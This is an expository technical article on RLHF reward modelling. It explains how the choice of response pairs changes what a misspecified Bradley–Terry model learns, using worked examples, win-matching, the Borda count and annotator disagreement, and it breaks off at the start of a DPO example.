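# How the choice of response pairs changes a misspecified Bradley–Terry reward model

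## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and misspecification

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

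Reward modeling turns human choices between pairs of texts into a score for every possible text, usually by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Human choices may not fit the model's assumptions. When they don't, the scores depend partly on which responses were compared.

### Collecting a comparison

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice of the better response. The annotator often works for a data vendor. In some interfaces, annotators rate their preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, which Anthropic used in its early work on Claude models. Anthropic's researchers converted the eight-point ratings to binary labels before training on them.

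The annotator's choice is relative. If both responses are wrong, the annotator can still pick one, and the record then shows only that it beat the other. It doesn't show how either would have compared with a third response the annotator didn't see.

Annotators disagree with each other, so we describe their preferences with a probability. The *choice probability* P(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator picks response y over response y'. If 60 of 100 annotators pick y, the estimate is 0.6.

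In practice, almost nobody asks 100 people about the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. With that much data, a leaderboard can score each chatbot separately, but a reward model has almost no data on each response and must later score responses that no annotator saw. It therefore has to compute scores from the text itself, so each comparison also shifts the scores of similar texts.

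### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A reward gap of zero means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. (Rewards also depend on the prompt. Since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, the notation here leaves it out.)

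Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 called the scores "playing strengths", and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Sun and colleagues set out assumptions under which this formula for contests also describes people comparing two texts. Suppose each response has a fixed underlying score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, the Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly the share of annotators who pick y. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead. The sigmoid is therefore an assumption about how annotators differ from one another. Sun and colleagues attribute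 its popularity over Thurstone's version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss,

L(r) = the average, over all comparisons, of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training a reward model is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one, and a lot when the chosen response scores far below.

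One pair is enough to see the loss at work. Say annotators pick y over y' 60% of the time, and write Δ for the gap r(y) − r(y'). The average loss on this pair is

L(Δ) = −0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ).

The derivative of the loss is σ(Δ) − 0.6, which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.6, or Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The loss is 0.693 at a gap of zero, falls to 0.673 at 0.41, and rises to 0.927 at a gap of 2, because so large a gap gives too little probability to the choice of y', which 40% made. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same behaviour in general terms, with training adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. With a single pair, they can always match exactly.

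The calculation determines the difference between the two rewards but not their individual values, which could be 0.41 and 0, or 100.41 and 100. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so only differences between those rewards are meaningful. Statisticians fix the values by convention, for example by setting one reward to zero or making them all sum to zero.

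### From scores to a trained model

A *policy*, in this literature, is a language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The reinforcement learning step looks for a policy whose responses earn a high reward on average, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood when the step began:

maximise (average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

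KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero only when the two agree. The number β sets the size of the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Without such a penalty, the policy tends to drift toward responses that the reward model overrates, since the reward is only a stand-in for what people want.

Lambert derives the exact solution of this problem. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Actual training only approximates this, but the formula shows how much a small reward gap can affect the policy. If the reference policy produces the two responses from the earlier pair equally often, their reward gap of 0.41 means that with β = 1 the trained policy produces the favoured response 1.5 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5 to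 the tenth power, or about 58, so a 60–40 split among annotators becomes a split of about 98–2 between the two responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward can grow large in the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the logistic loss, where the constant cancels. The loss is still the Bradley–Terry loss, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that when the policy network cannot express the true reward, the outcome generally depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

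*On-policy* response pairs are generated by the policy being trained, while *off-policy* pairs come from any other source, such as an older version of the policy, another company's model or a fixed dataset. Lambert notes that work on preference data uses these terms more loosely than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" means the latest version of the model, but people who collect comparisons often also use it for a slightly earlier checkpoint.

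The same policy can also produce quite different pairs depending on its *sampling temperature*, T. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sampling at temperature T raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This flattens the distribution when T is above 1 and sharpens it when T is below 1. For example, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Two low-temperature responses to the same prompt may be nearly identical, while high-temperature responses vary more and are more often poor.

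### When the model is wrong

Halpern and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model correctly specified when the true choice probabilities follow its formula for some reward. It is *misspecified* when no reward it allows reproduces them. If each response wins some of the time, misspecification requires at least three responses, because with only two, the difference between their rewards can be set to match the single choice probability.

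If annotators pick response A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model that fits both rates must score A 0.405 above B and B 0.405 above C. A then scores 0.81 above C, so the model predicts that annotators pick A over C 69% of the time. If they actually pick A over C 80% or 50% of the time, no three scores fit all three pairs.

Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting. Among n responses there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the model has only n−1 free scores to describe them. Three responses give three probabilities and two scores, while a hundred give 4,950 probabilities and 99 scores. The true probabilities would need to follow a very regular pattern for the model to be exactly right, and human choices don't, for several ordinary reasons. Adding annotators would measure the 80% more precisely but would not change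 it to 69%.

A simpler, well-known case of this situation is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the truth is y = x², with no noise, and we fit the line that minimises the average squared error. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specifications* (Brannath and Scharpenberg, 2014) gives a formula for the slope. For this curve, when the x-values are spread symmetrically around their mean, the slope is twice that mean. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 therefore give a slope of 1, while points spread evenly between 1 and 2 give a slope of 3. Adding more points spread evenly over the same interval would not change either slope.

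Neither analyst would necessarily notice. The first line is never off by more than 0.17 between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) makes both points in general form. Among populations that share the same true curve, the fitted line depends on where the x-values fall if and only if the curve is not straight, and over a narrow range almost any curve looks straight.

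Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, imagine a study of income and education among men and women in one industry. Income rises with education along the same curve for everyone, but the two groups have different distributions of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group finds two different slopes and wrongly concludes that schooling pays off differently for men and women. The slopes differ only because the groups are spread differently along the curve.

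In preference data, pairs of responses correspond to the x-values, the true choice probabilities to the curve, and the Bradley–Terry rewards to the straight line. The *pair distribution*, which is how often each unordered pair goes to annotators regardless of their answers, corresponds to the spread of the points. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry approximation that is closest on average over this distribution.

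In the income study, an economist mostly can't choose how much schooling people get. People who collect comparisons do choose which models write the responses, what temperature to use and which responses to show together, often for reasons of cost or convenience. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, their choice of pairs helps determine which reward the fit finds.

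## What the fitted reward converges to

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and annotators choose between them with these probabilities:

P(A ≻ B) = 0.60, P(A ≻ C) = 0.55, P(B ≻ C) = 0.80.

No Bradley–Terry reward matches the choice probabilities for all three pairs. Under the model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Those are 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C would have to be 6 to 1, a choice probability of 0.86. Annotators pick A over C only 55% of the time, which can happen when they disagree about what makes a response good.

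Even if these annotators' preferences stay the same and the data is unlimited, the rewards a model learns from them depend on which pairs they see. C's reward is set to zero by convention. If the annotators see all three pairs equally often, the rewards of A and B approach 0.70 and 0.77, and B ranks first. If each pair is instead two independent draws from a language model that produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, the rewards of A and B approach 0.87 and 0.60, and A ranks first.

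### Splitting the loss

The effect of the pairs on the logistic loss becomes visible once the comparisons are in groups, one group per pair.

Let w(y, y') be the pair distribution, the share of all comparisons that go to the pair y and y'. For one pair, write p for the true choice probability P(y ≻ y') and q for the fitted one, σ(r(y) − r(y')). As in the earlier 60–40 example, the expected loss on the pair is

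−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting the same expression with p in place of q splits it into two parts:

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The entropy measures how unpredictable the annotators are on this pair. It doesn't contain r, so no reward can lower it. The KL divergence is zero when the fitted probability equals the true one and positive otherwise. Averaging over pairs gives

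L(r) = constant + Σ w(y, y') · KL(p ‖ q), with the sum running over all pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any collection of prompts and responses. Since the constant has no effect on where the minimum lies, the fit converges to the reward whose choice probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones. This limit is the *projected reward*. (Statisticians call the search for the closest member of a family a projection.)

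If some reward makes every KL term zero, it minimizes the objective whatever the weights are. If no reward does, lowering the divergence on one pair eventually raises it on another, and the best compromise depends on how much weight the pair distribution gives each pair.

When the responses in the example are drawn independently, with C at 10%, 9 of every 13 comparisons between different responses are A–B, 2 are A–C, and 2 are B–C. Pairs of identical responses have a loss of ln 2 whatever the reward, so they only add to the constant. The table compares the two rewards under both pair distributions.

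| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Average KL, pairs equally frequent | Average KL, C rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True choice probabilities | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | | |
| Rewards (0.70, 0.77, 0) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Rewards (0.87, 0.60, 0) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.037 | 0.019 |

Each reward fits the annotators' preferences better than the other does under the pair distribution that produced it. When most comparisons are between A and B, the loss is lowest when the reward gets that pair nearly right, even if the errors are larger on the two pairs that involve C. Neither reward is a better estimate of the true reward, because annotators with these preferences have no true Bradley–Terry reward.

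### Matching wins

The decomposition identifies the projected reward as the solution of a minimisation problem. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a more useful description. For a single pair, the derivative with respect to the reward gap is the fitted probability minus the true one. Raising r(y) widens the gap in every pair that contains y, so at the minimum, for each response y,

Σ w(y, y') · [σ(r(y) − r(y')) − P(y ≻ y')] = 0, with the sum running over all other responses y'.

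In words, across all the pairs in which annotators saw a given response, it wins as often under the fitted model as it does in reality. The model can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors for each response cancel. The loss is convex in the scores, so any reward that satisfies these equations is a global minimum.

With all pairs equally frequent, A wins 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 of its two matchups on average, B wins 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20, and C wins 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. The fitted probabilities add up to the same total for each response, for example 0.48 + 0.67 = 1.15 for A. B ranks first because it has the most wins, even though most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Both of A's majorities are modest, while B beats C by a wide margin.

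The fit understates A's chances against B, B's against C, and C's against A, each by 11.7 percentage points. Each response therefore gets too little credit against one rival and too much against the other. With only three responses, win-matching always produces a cycle like this, in which the size of the error times the frequency of the pair is the same for all three pairs. When C is rare, A–B pairs are 4.5 times as common as either of the other pairs, so the A–B error is 4.5 times smaller, at 3.4 points compared with 15.4 for each of the others.

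Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic data. They computed true rewards for 16 items with a small neural network and derived the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities from them. For each prompt, they picked up to 20 random cycles of three items. Along each cycle, they moved the same small share of wins from the second item to the first, from the third to the second, and from the first to the third. Each item gained as much against one item in the cycle as it lost against the other, so its total wins stayed the same. The original rewards therefore still satisfied the win-matching condition, although the altered probabilities no longer followed the Bradley–Terry formula.

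They then trained networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, with five runs at each size:

| | Error in the reward | Error in choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities, 128 comparisons | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
| Original probabilities, 131,072 comparisons | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| Altered probabilities, 128 comparisons | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| Altered probabilities, 131,072 comparisons | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

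The error in the reward shrank in both settings, and at the largest size it was no worse for the altered probabilities. At that size, the error in the choice probabilities was still more than twice as large for the altered ones, because even the exact projected reward does not match them. The experiment is good evidence that training approaches the projection. But Pukdee and colleagues held the pair distribution fixed and chose the alterations so that the projected reward would not change, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when the pairs change.

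Win-matching for each response assumes that every response has its own free score. A reward model for text computes scores from the text, so the condition applies to features that responses share. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one feature might record whether a response contains a bulleted list. The derivative with respect to that feature's weight is zero when the response with the list wins as often under the fit as in the data, counted over all pairs in which exactly one response has a list. The two win rates can still differ within a smaller group, such as coding prompts, unless another feature picks out that group. If annotators like lists in recipes but dislike them in condolence letters, and the reward cannot make the value of a list depend on the type of prompt, then the weight on lists depends partly on the proportion of recipes among the prompts.

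### Pairs drawn from a policy

Developers often produce a pair by sampling twice from the same policy π. The pair y and y' then comes up with a frequency proportional to π(y)π(y'). Putting this into the win-matching condition and dividing by π(y) gives, for every response y that π can produce,

P(y ≻ π) = Σ π(y') · σ(r(y) − r(y')).

The left side is the *average win rate* of y, the chance that an annotator picks y over a response drawn from π. The right side is the same quantity under the fitted model. Both sides count a comparison of y with a copy of itself as half a win. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) derives this equality as a proposition. The equality does not apply to responses that π never produces, since annotators never see them.

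The right-hand side increases with r(y), so ranking responses by projected reward is the same as ranking them by average win rate against π. This is a weighted form of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals it beats, summed over all ballots. Here, each rival is weighted by how often the policy produces it.

The ranking in the example now follows without computing any rewards. Write a, b and c for the shares of A, B and C under π. Then

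P(A ≻ π) = 0.50a + 0.60b + 0.55c,

P(B ≻ π) = 0.40a + 0.50b + 0.80c.

A's lead is 0.10a + 0.10b − 0.25c. Since a + b = 1 − c, it equals 0.10 − 0.35c, which is positive exactly when c is below 2/7, or about 29%. B ranks first when c is above that. Only C's share affects which of A and B ranks higher. B therefore ranks first when the three shares are equal, since c is then 33%, and A ranks first when the shares are 45%, 45% and 10%.

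C ranks last of the three under either pair distribution, and a developer is unlikely to want the trained model to produce it. But how often C appears in the pairs determines whether A or B ranks first. B is much more likely than A to beat C, so B's fitted reward rises relative to A's as C appears more often.

When the pairs don't come from independent draws, the ranking depends directly on the three pair frequencies. Suppose annotators see A–C and B–C pairs equally often. The win-matching equations then imply that A ranks first when more than 5/13 of all comparisons, about 38%, are between A and B. An equal split among the three pairs gives A–B 33%, so moving just over five comparisons in every hundred from the pairs with C to the A–B pair reverses the order.

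Reinforcement learning can then magnify the result, as it did with the 60–40 split. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the best policy for the rewards (0.70, 0.77, 0) produces B twice as often as A. The best policy for (0.87, 0.60, 0) produces A about 14 times as often as B.

### Dependence on the pairs means the model is wrong

The result in the example holds for any table of choice probabilities that doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Munos and colleagues prove this for pairs drawn from a policy, using little more than the equality of average win rates.

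Let r be the projected reward for pairs from π, and suppose that r gets the pair y and z wrong, so that its fitted probability for y over z differs from P(y ≻ z). Construct a new policy π' by mixing. Half of its responses come from π as before, and the other half are always z. The average win rate of y against this mixture is

P(y ≻ π') = ½ P(y ≻ π) + ½ P(y ≻ z).

The same equation holds for the fitted probabilities under r. The true and fitted values of P(y ≻ π) agree by win-matching, but those of P(y ≻ z) differ by assumption, so r gives the wrong average win rate for y against π'. Win-matching for π' requires its projected reward to give the correct rate, so that reward can't be r or r plus a constant.

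With equal shares of A, B and C, the fit matches A's true average win rate of 55% but gives A about a 48% chance against B instead of 60%. Adding extra copies of B until those copies make up half of all responses raises A's true average to 57.5%, halfway between 55% and 60%. The old rewards would give only 51.6%, halfway between 55% and about 48%. To match the new average, A's reward has to rise relative to at least one of the others. A now ranks first, since the extra copies of B have reduced C's share to one sixth.

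Munos and colleagues state in their theorem that the reward gap between y and z changes, but this proof establishes only that the gap between y and some response changes. This slightly weaker result is enough to show that the reward depends on the sampling policy.

The two responses in a pair need not be drawn independently either. Under any pair distribution, the errors for each response cancel at the projected reward. If annotators see one badly fitted pair more often and the other pairs keep their relative proportions, the errors no longer cancel at the old projected reward.

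Conversely, suppose the Bradley–Terry model is right, so some reward r* reproduces every choice probability. Every KL term in the decomposition is then zero at r*, so no other reward can do better under any pair distribution. Training therefore recovers the true choice probabilities on the pairs that annotators compare, as Pukdee and colleagues note in a corollary to their theorem. Together, the two directions imply that the limit depends on the sampling policy exactly when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the responses that the policy produces.

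The fitted reward depends on the choice of pairs because the model gives each response a single number. Munos and colleagues contrast reward models with preference models, networks that take two responses as input and output the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Such a network can learn 0.60, 0.55 and 0.80 as three separate probabilities. If it is flexible enough and has enough data, it outputs the true choice probability for a pair however often that pair appeared. They add that some dependence may remain with limited data or an imperfect network, because accuracy on a pair still depends on how much data covers it. A preference model also doesn't provide a score to maximise, so developers who use one need a different training objective.

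### The same result in general statistics

Most of this theory predates language models by decades. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that, under general conditions, the maximum likelihood estimator still converges when the model is wrong. Its limit is the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. White credits earlier work by Peter Huber, who gave very general conditions for convergence, and by Robert Berk, who had mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation in passing.

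The limit may not equal a quantity the researcher cares about. White also found that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification, and derived replacements.

A Bradley–Terry fit models the annotators' choices but not how the pairs came about. Its likelihood is therefore a conditional likelihood, and Vuong extended White's analysis to that case in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Vuong emphasises that conditional estimation is robust to a wrong model of the conditioning variables, which here are the pairs, so a developer can fit a reward without any theory of where the pairs came from. But when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the reward that the fit converges to still depends on where they came from.

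*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) calls an estimated quantity misspecified if it changes with the distribution of the inputs, and well-specified if it does not. The paper proves that when an estimate solves an equation averaged over the inputs, as the projected reward does, it is well-specified if and only if a single value solves the equation at every input separately. For a Bradley–Terry model with a free score per response, the inputs are pairs and the averaged equation is win-matching. Solving it at every pair separately means reproducing every choice probability. The result therefore implies both directions of the dependence theorem, without assuming independent draws.

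Buja and colleagues add that well-specification is an ideal and that real data only ever show degrees of misspecification. On that view, it is more useful to ask how much a reward model's scores would change under other plausible choices of pairs. For example, if annotators picked A over C 84% of the time instead of 55%, the model would still be wrong, because it requires 86%, but A would rank above B whatever mix of responses they were compared against.

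In their earlier work on linear regression, *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) warn that researchers who pool studies whose inputs covered different ranges see "parameter heterogeneity" and may look for a substantive cause. Two companies could likewise hire the same annotators and train the same network, but get reward models that rank responses differently because they used different response pairs, even though neither made an error in labeling or training.

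### Sampling noise and missing comparisons

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the choice of pairs affects the reward model, because some sets of pairs give noisier estimates than others and some leave out comparisons altogether.

More data reduces sampling noise. When all pairs in the example are equally frequent, B's projected lead over A is 0.07. After 1,000 comparisons in total, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.09, so A will often come out ahead by chance. After 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.009, and B comes out ahead almost every time. When C is rare, more data makes the opposite ranking equally certain. Collecting ten times as much of each dataset would therefore strengthen the disagreement between them.

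When the Bradley–Terry model is right, noise is the only thing that the pairs affect, provided that they link all the responses. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat responses as points and comparisons as lines between them. For a fixed set of responses, the estimates converge to the true rewards if every response connects to every other, directly or through intermediates, and if the number of comparisons on each line keeps growing. Their main result covers large collections. If the true rewards lie within a bounded range and the graph is sufficiently well connected, then with high probability the error in the estimated gap between responses i and j is at most a constant times

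√(R(i, j) · log n) + (log n)²/λ,

where n is the number of responses. The quantity λ, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the whole graph is. The quantity R(i, j) comes from electrical engineering. Replace every comparison with a wire of resistance 1, and R(i, j) is the resistance of the whole network between i and j.

For instance, 100 comparisons between A and B act like 100 parallel wires, with a resistance of 1/100. Adding 100 comparisons between A and C and another 100 between B and C creates a second route with a resistance of 2/100. Together, the two parallel routes have a resistance of 1/150. The first term of the bound scales with the square root of the resistance, so it falls by about 18%, even without more comparisons between A and B. The indirect comparisons help because, under a correct model, they estimate the same gap as the direct ones.

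Under the annotators' actual preferences, direct and indirect comparisons of A and B disagree. Direct comparisons put A ahead of B by 0.41, the reward gap that corresponds to a 60% win rate. In comparisons with C, A leads C by 0.20 and B leads C by 1.39, which puts B ahead of A by 1.19. The gap in the projected reward falls between these two estimates, at a point that depends on the number of comparisons along each route. If all three pairs are compared equally often, B is ahead by 0.07. If comparisons with C are rare, A is ahead by 0.26. A design chosen for its precision under Han and colleagues' bound can therefore also change the reward that the fit converges to.

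Misspecification also changes the noise in the fitted reward. Buja and colleagues show that even if points lie exactly on a curve, straight lines fitted to two random samples of the points will differ, because the samples cover different parts of the curve. A misspecified reward model likewise varies from one dataset to the next both because different annotators answer and because different pairs come up. Textbook standard errors assume a correct model and can miss the variation that comes from the pairs. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues compared them with standard errors that remain valid under misspecification. The valid ones ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the textbook values, and some apparently significant effects no longer looked convincing.

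Missing comparisons can also leave rewards undetermined. If annotators compare only A with B, however many times they do so, the data contain no information about C, and its reward could be anything. Even if comparisons link all the responses, the fitted rewards may not be finite. Han and colleagues cite a condition from Ford (1957): a unique fit exists only if, however one divides the responses into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A response that has never lost violates this condition, and its estimated reward grows without limit. The training data for text reward models usually violate it, since most responses appear in a single comparison. These models avoid infinite scores because they compute rewards from features that many responses share and because developers stop training early or penalise large weights. The score of a response that no annotator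 has seen is then an extrapolation from similar texts.

When the Bradley–Terry model is right, it can fill in missing pairs. Two of the three pairs in the example would be enough to recover all the rewards, and the prediction for the third pair would be correct. With the actual choice probabilities, the outcome depends entirely on which pair is missing:

| Missing pair | Rewards of A, B, C | Ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
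|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 1.79, 1.39, 0 | A, B, C | A over C: 0.86 | 0.55 |
| B–C | 0.20, −0.20, 0 | A, C, B | B over C: 0.45 | 0.80 |
| A–B | 0.20, 1.39, 0 | B, A, C | A over B: 0.23 | 0.60 |

All three fits match their own data exactly, because two free reward gaps can always match two choice probabilities. Testing the model on new comparisons of the same two pairs would therefore reveal no error. In two of the three cases, the model gets the majority preference on the missing pair backwards, which only comparisons of that pair could reveal.

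## Working out how the model is wrong

To correct a misspecified Bradley–Terry model, a developer needs to know why it is wrong. Annotators may disagree, the network that computes the rewards may be unable to express the right ones, or the procedure that produced the pairs may also have determined their labels, in a pattern that no reward can match. In all three cases the fitted reward depends on the pairs, but the remedies differ. A larger network, for example, won't reduce disagreement between annotators.

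### Annotators who disagree

The odd-looking choice probabilities for A, B and C (0.60, 0.55 and 0.80) can arise even if every annotator always chooses according to their own ranking. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A > B > C, 40% rank them B > C > A, 15% rank them A > C > B, and 5% rank them C > A > B. Then 40 + 15 + 5 = 60% pick A over B, 40 + 15 = 55% pick A over C, and 40 + 40 = 80% pick B over C. A is divisive, with 55% of annotators ranking it first and 40% ranking it last, while only 20% rank B last.

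Annotators who each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly can cause the same problem. For example, suppose a question has a detailed, a brief and a vague answer. The 55% of annotators who like detail give these answers rewards of 4.39, 2.20 and 0. The other 45% find the detailed answer as useless as the vague one, so they give rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.

| | Detailed over brief | Brief over vague | Detailed over vague |
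|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like detail (55%) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Other annotators (45%) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Everyone together | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Each group's row fits the model, but the bottom row doesn't. Under the model, its odds of 1.17 to 1 and 9 to 1 would multiply to 10.6 to 1, making the last entry 0.91. The mismatch arises because the sigmoid flattens at high probabilities. Among people who like detail, the detailed answer already beats the brief one 90% of the time, so replacing the brief answer with the weaker vague one can add only 9 percentage points. The same replacement would produce a much bigger increase for a single annotator who was nearly indifferent between the detailed and brief answers.

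*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses cycles to prove that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry annotators have no Bradley–Terry representation. In the example, if three randomly drawn people each judge a different pair, there is an 11% chance that their choices form the cycle detailed over brief, brief over vague and vague over detailed. The chance of the opposite cycle is under 4%. Under any single Bradley–Terry reward, the two chances are equal, because the probability of a set of outcomes depends only on how often each response wins, and each response wins once in either cycle.

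### What the fit does with disagreement

If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the detailed answer wins an average of 0.54 + 0.77 = 1.31 of its two matchups, and the brief one wins 0.46 + 0.90 = 1.36. The fitted model therefore gives the brief answer the higher reward. Yet 54% of annotators prefer the detailed answer, and its average reward across annotators is also higher (2.42 against 2.20).

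Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove the general rule that the fitted reward ranks one response above another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the responses in the set.

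The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to reach annotators, the data are unlimited, and each response has its own free score. The paper also adds a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Under these assumptions, the theorem is a special case of win-matching, which holds whatever the source of the disagreement.

The first condition rarely holds for language models. When the responses in each pair are drawn independently from a policy, the reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against that policy, so the detailed answer ranks first if the policy produces the vague one less than 23% of the time. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) drew its non-uniform candidates mostly from the model's own predictions, and the fitted order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. Whether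 the theorem describes a deployed reward model therefore depends partly on how the developers drew the pairs.

Whether ranking the brief answer first is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromise, because it ranks broadly acceptable responses above polarising ones. Critics say this gives bland responses an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with average utility across people. The two give the same ranking if the variation from hidden context is independent and identically distributed across responses and a mild technical condition holds. In the example, the variation is not identically distributed, because annotators disagree about the detailed answer but agree about the other two.

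Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Seeing the information bothers them only slightly and helps a minority a great deal, but a comparison records only which response someone preferred, so the data don't show how strongly the minority benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone can always recover the average-utility order, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Choosing different pairs therefore can't guarantee that order, and a developer who wants it needs another kind of feedback.

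Some developers remove disagreement between labelers before fitting by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the fit into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. With the preferences over A, B and C from the start of this section, A wins both of its contests and ranks first, however rarely C appears. But a 55–45 split then counts the same as a unanimous vote, and the method needs several labels per pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

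Another approach is to measure how much the hidden context matters. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include the criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a mean and a variance for each response's reward, then computed the share of the variation in reward explained by differences between responses. That share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

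The mixture affected safety too. On jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful response 52% of the time. The rate was 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both. Another variant outputs a full distribution over reward values. Scoring each response by the bottom end of its distribution cut this variant's rate from 32% to 13% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A low score under this method can mean that the annotators' criteria conflict, which a single average would hide.

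In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators disagreed substantially on the same items but produced identical rankings of six models. The same perturbation changed the order of a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86. A reward model has to score individual responses, so a stable six-model leaderboard is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who does the labelling.

### A reward class that is too small

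Now suppose that people share one reward and the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices perfectly, but the network can't express that reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Three responses have true rewards (1, 2, 0). The policy has one parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, where all three are equally likely.

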